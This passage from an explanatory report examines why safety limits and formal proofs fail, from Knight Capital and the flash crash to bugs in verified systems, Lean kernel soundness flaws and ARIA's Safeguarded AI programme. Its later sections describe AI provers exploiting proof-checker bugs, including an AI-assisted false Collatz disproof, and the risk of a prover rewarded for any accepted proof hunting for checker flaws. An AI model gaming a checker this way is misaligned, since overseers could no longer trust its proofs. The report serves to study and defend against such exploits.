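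After 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in others. Its gross position of about $6.65 billion was more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. At the average rate, the position would have passed that limit in less than a second. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the position's final value. The same percentage loss on a $2 million position would have been about $140,000.

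People reacted too slowly to replace an automatic limit. Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. During trading, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse because those servers then started Power Peg too.

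A proof about the new code would not have covered the server that lacked it. No mechanism enforced the position limit, so there was nothing to prove correct. Checking which version each server ran could have revealed the first problem, and trying to push the account past $2 million to see whether trading stopped could have revealed the second. The agent software had the same kind of fault, because its developers declared time limits but did not enforce them, though they found the fault by testing.

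### The flash crash: the wrong quantity

The last case is the flash crash, the sudden fall in US share prices on 6 May 2010. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report that staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published that year.

At 2:32 p.m., with the market already falling, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

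A limit on a seller's share of trading normally slows the seller down when few others are trading. Its designer assumes that high volume means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing many of the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

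If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If traders resell the same contracts to one another until the volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, although nobody new wants to own the contracts. The extra sales can lead to more trading, which raises the program's allowance again.

The program finished in about 20 minutes, selling an average of 3,750 contracts a minute. The same firm had sold a similar number earlier that year with a method that did consider price and time, and that sale took more than five hours, at fewer than 250 contracts a minute. CME, which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, later confirmed that the firm's sales were less than 9 per cent of volume over the period, so the program had stayed within its limit.

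Between 2:41 and 2:45 p.m. the price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent. At 2:45:28 an automatic control at CME stopped trading for five seconds, because further sales could have pushed the price outside a preset range. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover, even though the program kept selling its remaining 40,000 or so contracts.

The pause gave buyers time to return, and the CFTC and SEC staff credited it with helping to stop the fall in the E-Mini. It did not stop many individual shares from falling further. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their values shortly before, including some at a penny a share.

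It would have been easy to prove that the program never sold more than 9 per cent of recent volume, but that proof would not have covered its effect on prices. Its users could also have set a lowest acceptable price and proved that the program never sold below it, but that would have covered only the firm's own trades. A proof about the whole market would need a model of how everyone else reacts, and nobody has one that is reliable enough.

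How much of the crash the program caused is still uncertain. CME pointed out that the program made more than half of its sales while the market was rising. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the following year. The limit was faulty either way, because it let the program sell faster just as buyers were disappearing.

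### Sorting the causes

The table gives the main fault in each limit and what a proof could have done about it.

| Cause | Case | Assumption that failed | Would a proof have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong range | Ariane 5 | Velocity stays within Ariane 4's range | Yes, if it covered Ariane 5's trajectory |
| Error accumulating over time | Patriot | The battery runs for only a few hours | Yes, if it included rounding and running time |
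| Limit per action but not in total | 737 MAX | Pilots undo each command before the next | Only if it didn't assume that they would |
| Limit declared but not connected | Knight Capital | Someone or something stops trading at $2 million | No, but a test of the installed system would have |
| Wrong quantity limited | Flash crash | High volume means many willing buyers | No, because the limit held |

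Patriot and the 737 MAX had a limit on each step but not on the number of steps. Patriot could count any number of clock ticks between restarts, and MCAS could issue any number of commands. An engineer has to look for different things in the two systems, because Patriot's error was too small to notice in a short test, while a single MCAS command was large, deliberate and within its approved limit.

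Some cases fit more than one row. The Scud's speed was outside the range Patriot's designers had planned for, and Ariane 5's velocity was outside the range planned for its software. Power Peg limited the size of each small order but no longer limited the total.

### What five failures cannot show

We can't work out from these cases how often limits fail, since each is included only because something went badly wrong. Suppose one kind of limit fails five of the 1,000 times it has to act, and another fails five times out of ten. Investigators would write five reports about each, although the first fails 0.5 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. To calculate the rate, we would also need to know how often limits worked, but successes, such as a light curtain stopping a blade in time, rarely lead to an official report.

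Aviation at least has records of how many flights take place. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Even this rate doesn't measure how well limits work, because most flights never test them and many crashes have other causes.

Failures that do no harm are easy to miss too. The Lion Air flight on the day before the crash should have counted as a serious incident, which Indonesian rules require KNKT to investigate. The captain reported disagreements in airspeed and altitude but not the stall warning or the difficulty controlling the aircraft, and the airline treated the flight as an ordinary technical problem. In the Gulf War, US commanders chose not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Army learned of the shift in the range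 gate because the Israelis did use recorders.

The table also cannot show which cause is most common. It has one case for each cause because the cases were chosen to be different. A list of the five most expensive or five most recent failures might contain the same cause several times. Single events are equally weak evidence that a limit worked. The E-Mini recovered after a five-second pause, but it might have recovered without one, and there was no comparable market without a pause to check against.

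## What must be shown before a proof covers the deployed system?

The limits on MCAS and the flash-crash program held but did not prevent the harm, and nothing enforced Knight Capital's limit. A proof about the software would not have revealed any of these three faults. Such a proof covers only some of the steps between what people want and what an installed machine does, and engineers need other evidence for the rest.

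### Five links

For the press controller and its light curtain, the argument has five links:

| Link | What has to be true | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Stopping the blade within 0.20 seconds is enough to protect a hand | Judgement, informed by measured hand speeds and past accidents |
| Model and plant | The brake stops the blade as quickly as the model assumes | Tests, then monitoring as the brake wears |
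| Code and model | The program signals the brake whenever the model requires it, and in time | Proof |
| Compiler, hardware and code | The processor does what the source code says, at the modelled speed | Proof for a few compilers, tests for processors |
| Installation and use | The press runs the analysed version with the right settings, and nobody moves the curtain | Inspection, monitoring and working procedures |

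If any row is false, the guarantee fails. Suppose a proof makes the third row certain, and the engineers are 99 per cent sure of each of the other four. The chance that at least one of those four is false could be as high as 4 per cent, and more work on the proof won't reduce it.

Proofs can sometimes extend beyond the third row. VeriPhy's proofs, for example, extend to machine code, and a run-time monitor can detect some departures from the model of the plant. For the last row, an automatic check can confirm that every machine runs the analysed version. Engineers have to repeat that check after every update, and often have to redo the proof.

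Showing that the specification captures what people want is the hardest step, because a proof can start only from what somebody has written down. Engineers can still test the specification, for example by breaking the program on purpose and running the verifier again. If the broken program passes, the specification has left something out.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for breaks in this chain. They spent more than eight months studying three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers store copies of the same data and must keep them consistent despite network faults. All three had computer-checked proofs.

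The researchers read the code and documentation and tested the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs:

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server erased its saved data before it had safely written the replacement, so a crash in between lost the data |
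| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a test program could never fail |

The *shim layer* is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. Many came from a wrong assumption about the outside world. Verdi's server, for instance, was written as if every client request would arrive whole, and it crashed when only part of one arrived.

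Together, two of the tool bugs made the build tool accept every program, including programs that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet's package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover couldn't start. The build tool read the verifier's first message, found no errors in it, and stopped reading before it reached the message that the prover had died.

The dispute over IronFleet's specification shows how hard the first link is to settle. IronFleet's servers ignored duplicate requests, which would prevent a repeated payment request from being processed twice. Researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover duplicates, and added a comment to the code saying so. The proof therefore did not guarantee this protection, even if a user expected it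 to.

Three of the shim-layer bugs involved resource limits. In one, a Verdi server that had been offline would try to fetch every request it had missed from the leader. If there were more than 500,000, the leader ran out of stack memory and crashed, and the returning server could then crash each new leader in turn. The function responsible came from verified code, but the proof covered only its result, not its memory use. IronFleet's developers had avoided a related problem by proving that every message would fit into a network packet.

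Fonseca and colleagues also searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, and found none. They then sampled 555 bug reports, covering a year, from four unverified systems. Twelve concerned the protocols, with at least one from each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But protocols are notoriously hard to implement, so finding no protocol errors in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked.

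Three prototypes are too few to give a failure rate, but an earlier study of compilers, which Fonseca and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern. It found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. None of the CompCert bugs were in its verified optimisation passes, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer's account of a more recent test.

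The shim layers, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base, so they are practical to test thoroughly. The researchers' testing tools, which targeted these components, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Bugs in machine-checked programs in 2026

That more recent test concerned lean-zip, a file-compression library with code and proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) credits it to Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, and the AI agent Claude Code, which needed about 660 sessions over two months. One of its main theorems is that compressing any input smaller than 1 GiB and then decompressing it returns the original data.

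In April 2026 the programmer had a Claude agent attack the library. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up if it learned the code was verified. After more than 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs outside that code.

The first bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. A malicious 156-byte file could set n to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 made the total wrap around to 23, so the program reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them. The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no theorems. That code used the size a file declared without checking it, and ran out of memory.

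The round-trip theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that both left their input unchanged. It covers only files that the library itself compressed, so it gives no protection against a file an attacker made by hand. Other theorems have to rule out both cases.

Bugs have turned up in commercial products too. Cryspen advertises its cryptographic library, libcrux, as formally verified. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reports that Symbolic Software sent Cryspen four sets of fixes in two days, some for security vulnerabilities. This is one company's account of another's work, but it illustrates that buyers can't tell from the word "verified" which parts of a product have a proof and what the proof establishes.

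Sometimes a proof covers only the design, and nobody has proved that the code matches it. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, but most programmers who implement it have no proof that their code matches it. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes the resulting errors. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this finding, but it also argues that there would be many times more bugs without the specification.

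A proof may also fail to cover the deployed system if the compiled code behaves differently from the definition used in the proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a string. By its logical definition, the function returns an empty string when the starting position is far beyond the end, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Because Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, the security firm could prove that the same string was both empty and not empty. Any statement can be proved from such a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

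### When an AI writes the proof

The proof of seL4 took 20 to 25 person-years, by published estimates. If AI agents can prove useful properties of a library in two months, proofs become practical for much more software, including some of the shim layers where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs they reported.

Proofs are also becoming too long for anyone to read. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. A reader has to trust the proof checker and focus on whether the theorem is the right one. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects people's attention to move to specifications and assumptions for the same reason.

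An AI can also search for weaknesses in the checker. Fonseca and colleagues explain the reliability of verified code by a kind of redundancy, since an error gets through only if the program is wrong and a flaw in the specification or the verifier hides that exact error. Suppose one program in 100 has an error and the checker misses one error in 1,000. If the two are independent, one program in 100,000 is wrong and passes. This calculation fails if an AI prover is rewarded for any proof the checker accepts, because it can keep trying until it finds a flaw in the checker.

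A bug in a proof checker can make it accept a false proof, as happened with Lean in July 2026. Lean relies on a kernel, a small program that checks every proof. Lean (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that could make the kernel accept any statement. Three days after the fix, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. He had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it exploited another bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* states that the developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

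The usual defence is to use several independently written kernels. Lean (2026) lists four, and if one accepts a proof that another rejects, one of them has a bug. Kumar's false proof also passed a second kernel. According to Lean (2026), that kernel had an unrelated bug, and Kumar exploited both at once. Independent kernels protect well against accidents, since an honest mistake is unlikely to hit two different flaws, but a prover that is looking for flaws can combine them.

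Lean can also list the assumptions a proof depends on. This list exposed the trick with Fermat's theorem because it included the compiler, but it showed nothing unusual for the July bug. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, who expects more such bugs: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

A malicious program could exploit Hulin's bug only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. A company that accepts proofs from an AI agent can prevent such attacks by checking the proofs in a separate process that the agent can't influence. An attack using Kumar's bug could still succeed, so the company should also keep every proof and recheck them all when somebody fixes the kernel.

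### How certifiers handle the gap

Aviation authorities accept a proof as evidence for particular claims about the software, not as evidence that an aircraft is safe, and they ask for other evidence about the rest.

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives. Some concern requirements, such as whether they are accurate and consistent. Others concern code, tests, and control over which version goes into the aircraft. One objective includes a check of stack use and worst-case execution time (WCET), so a WCET bound can count directly towards certification.

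A supplement, DO-333, sets out when a proof can earn credit towards these objectives, alongside or in place of reviews and tests. Its conditions follow the links in the chain:

- The method must be *sound*, which means that it never reports that a property holds when it might not.
- The manufacturer has to justify every assumption behind the analysis.
- If the proof is about source code, the manufacturer has to show that the property survives compilation before claiming credit for the executable program.
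- Some tests on the real computer are still necessary, because the proof doesn't cover the hardware.

If a tool replaces work a person would otherwise do, and nobody checks its output, the manufacturer also has to *qualify* the tool by producing evidence that it is reliable enough for that use. Brossard points out that if anyone had used Lean for DO-333 evidence, the July bug would have undermined that evidence until they rechecked the proofs with a corrected kernel.

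Even before DO-333 existed, Airbus had replaced some unit tests with proofs for part of the A380's most critical software. This mainly saves money, because a proof covers all inputs to a routine and engineers don't have to write and maintain hundreds of tests for it.

#### Safety cases

DO-178C covers software. For a whole system, regulators in several industries ask for a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain introduced this requirement for offshore oil installations in 1992, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

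A safety case for the press would start from the claim that the moving blade will never touch anyone's hand. It would divide this into smaller claims and give evidence for each: a WCET analysis for the software, stopping tests for the brake, the standard's figure for hand speed, and a schedule of inspections. One claim has to be that the list of claims is complete, and the evidence for that is mostly judgement. A good safety case makes these weak points easy to find. The proof supports only one of the smaller claims, and a reader can see which others must hold for it to matter.

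The method can't make people look honestly for problems. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it.

### Can the world be modelled well enough?

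Some researchers want to use proof against the dangers of AI in general, well beyond limits on time and money. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro set out one such plan in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), and David Dalrymple and colleagues set out another in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The second has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
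- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The small robot in the corridor already has all three. Its world model is the equation for its motion, its specification is that it never reaches the obstacle, and its verifier is KeYmaera X. The proposals would extend this approach to systems such as power grids and machines that make DNA.

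Their strongest argument is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. People may not understand how a very capable AI arrives at a design and may not trust its motives, but if the design comes with a proof, a small trusted program can check the proof. Tests can't offer the same protection, because an adversary can look for cases nobody tested.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers are in the physical and social world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They could use it to check for errors in the code, but not to establish that the rover would land safely. Roughly half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounted for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure. On those figures, perfect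 software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

The gap is far wider for biology. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The amount of data would also be a problem. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would need 1.4 million petabytes.

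Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. A buyer can't confirm that every transistor matches the design, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything.

#### The replies

A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that Dickson attacks a much more ambitious goal than the proposals need. Proving that a DNA machine can't make certain known pathogens, for example, doesn't require simulating a body. The commenter also listed other narrow goals from the proposals, including a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI hardware that stops working after a set time.

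No procedure can verify every program, but engineers can design programs that can be verified. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro said he thinks they can do the same with physical systems. He wants to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, for example by proving that a device never leaks its cryptographic keys. He also argued that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary life, so models of physical systems have a firm foundation.

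Other readers disputed that last step, arguing that even if the laws are complete, nobody can calculate from them how a large system behaves. Engineers instead use approximations suited to each problem, check them by experiment, and add generous margins for what the approximations leave out.

Another reader noted that a proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that an attacker can't make it misbehave. Proving that the program won't harm anything else is much harder. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. To rule this out, a proof would need to describe every system the program could reach, and people and cells are harder to describe than software.

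Omohundro accepted part of another objection, that a dangerous AI could act outside the protected infrastructure. He called the problem "potentially huge" and said his long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure. He expects the risk to be highest before that happens.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the harm is specified. If engineers can build a barrier that the harm has to pass through, the model only has to describe the barrier. A proof that payments never exceed a budget therefore doesn't need a model of the economy. Likewise, a DNA machine could come with a proof that it never makes a sequence on a banned list. Whether the list contains every dangerous sequence is a question for biologists, and Dickson's argument still holds for that question. It also holds for harms such as misinformation, where the effect depends on who reads a message and what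 they do next.

Two other objections are weaker or less complete. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI verifying itself are *NP-complete*, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. But this result concerns the worst case, and tools routinely solve the integer linear programming in WCET analysis for real programs, although it is just as hard in general. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but objects to substituting this for other safety work. Anyone who used only verified tools would have trouble competing with people who used generally capable AI.

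Events since 2024 have favoured Omohundro on proofs and Dickson on models and data. Omohundro relied on forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a mathematics PhD by 2026, and the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests they were about right. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but argued that it would not soon help as much with models and data. The successes in this section are all in software and mathematics, which don't require measuring the physical world first.

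### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, is backing. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in places like power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers", systems that allow only actions that come with a proof of safety.

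The programme has changed a lot since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected, so there was little point in paying a team to train special ones to write proofs. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for building models, specifications and proofs, and will release the tools as open source. Dalrymple also argued that an AI would find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The Lean bugs of the following July qualify that argument, because an AI may be able to exploit bugs in the checker itself.

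Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In it, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and changes the programme's aim to making society more resilient by securing important software and hardware. Ammann also takes up Dickson's question of whether a proof applies to the machine in front of the buyer, treats it as unsolved, and calls for research on how a regulator could check a company's proof without seeing the company's secrets.

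According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android phones. ARIA will finish its first round of projects on physical systems but has dropped a planned second round. Its stated reason is that security is more urgent now that powerful AI is widely available, so the decision isn't evidence that modelling physical systems had failed. But the programme will produce less evidence on the question that divides Dickson and Omohundro.

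The new focus has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier US military programme in which engineers put verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles, one of them a helicopter that carries a crew. Ammann notes that the components held up under sustained attack by professional testers. ARIA is also combining proof with attack. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* describes a call that offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds a verified product, which a separate team then tries to break into with AI tools. The programme runs until the end of 2027.
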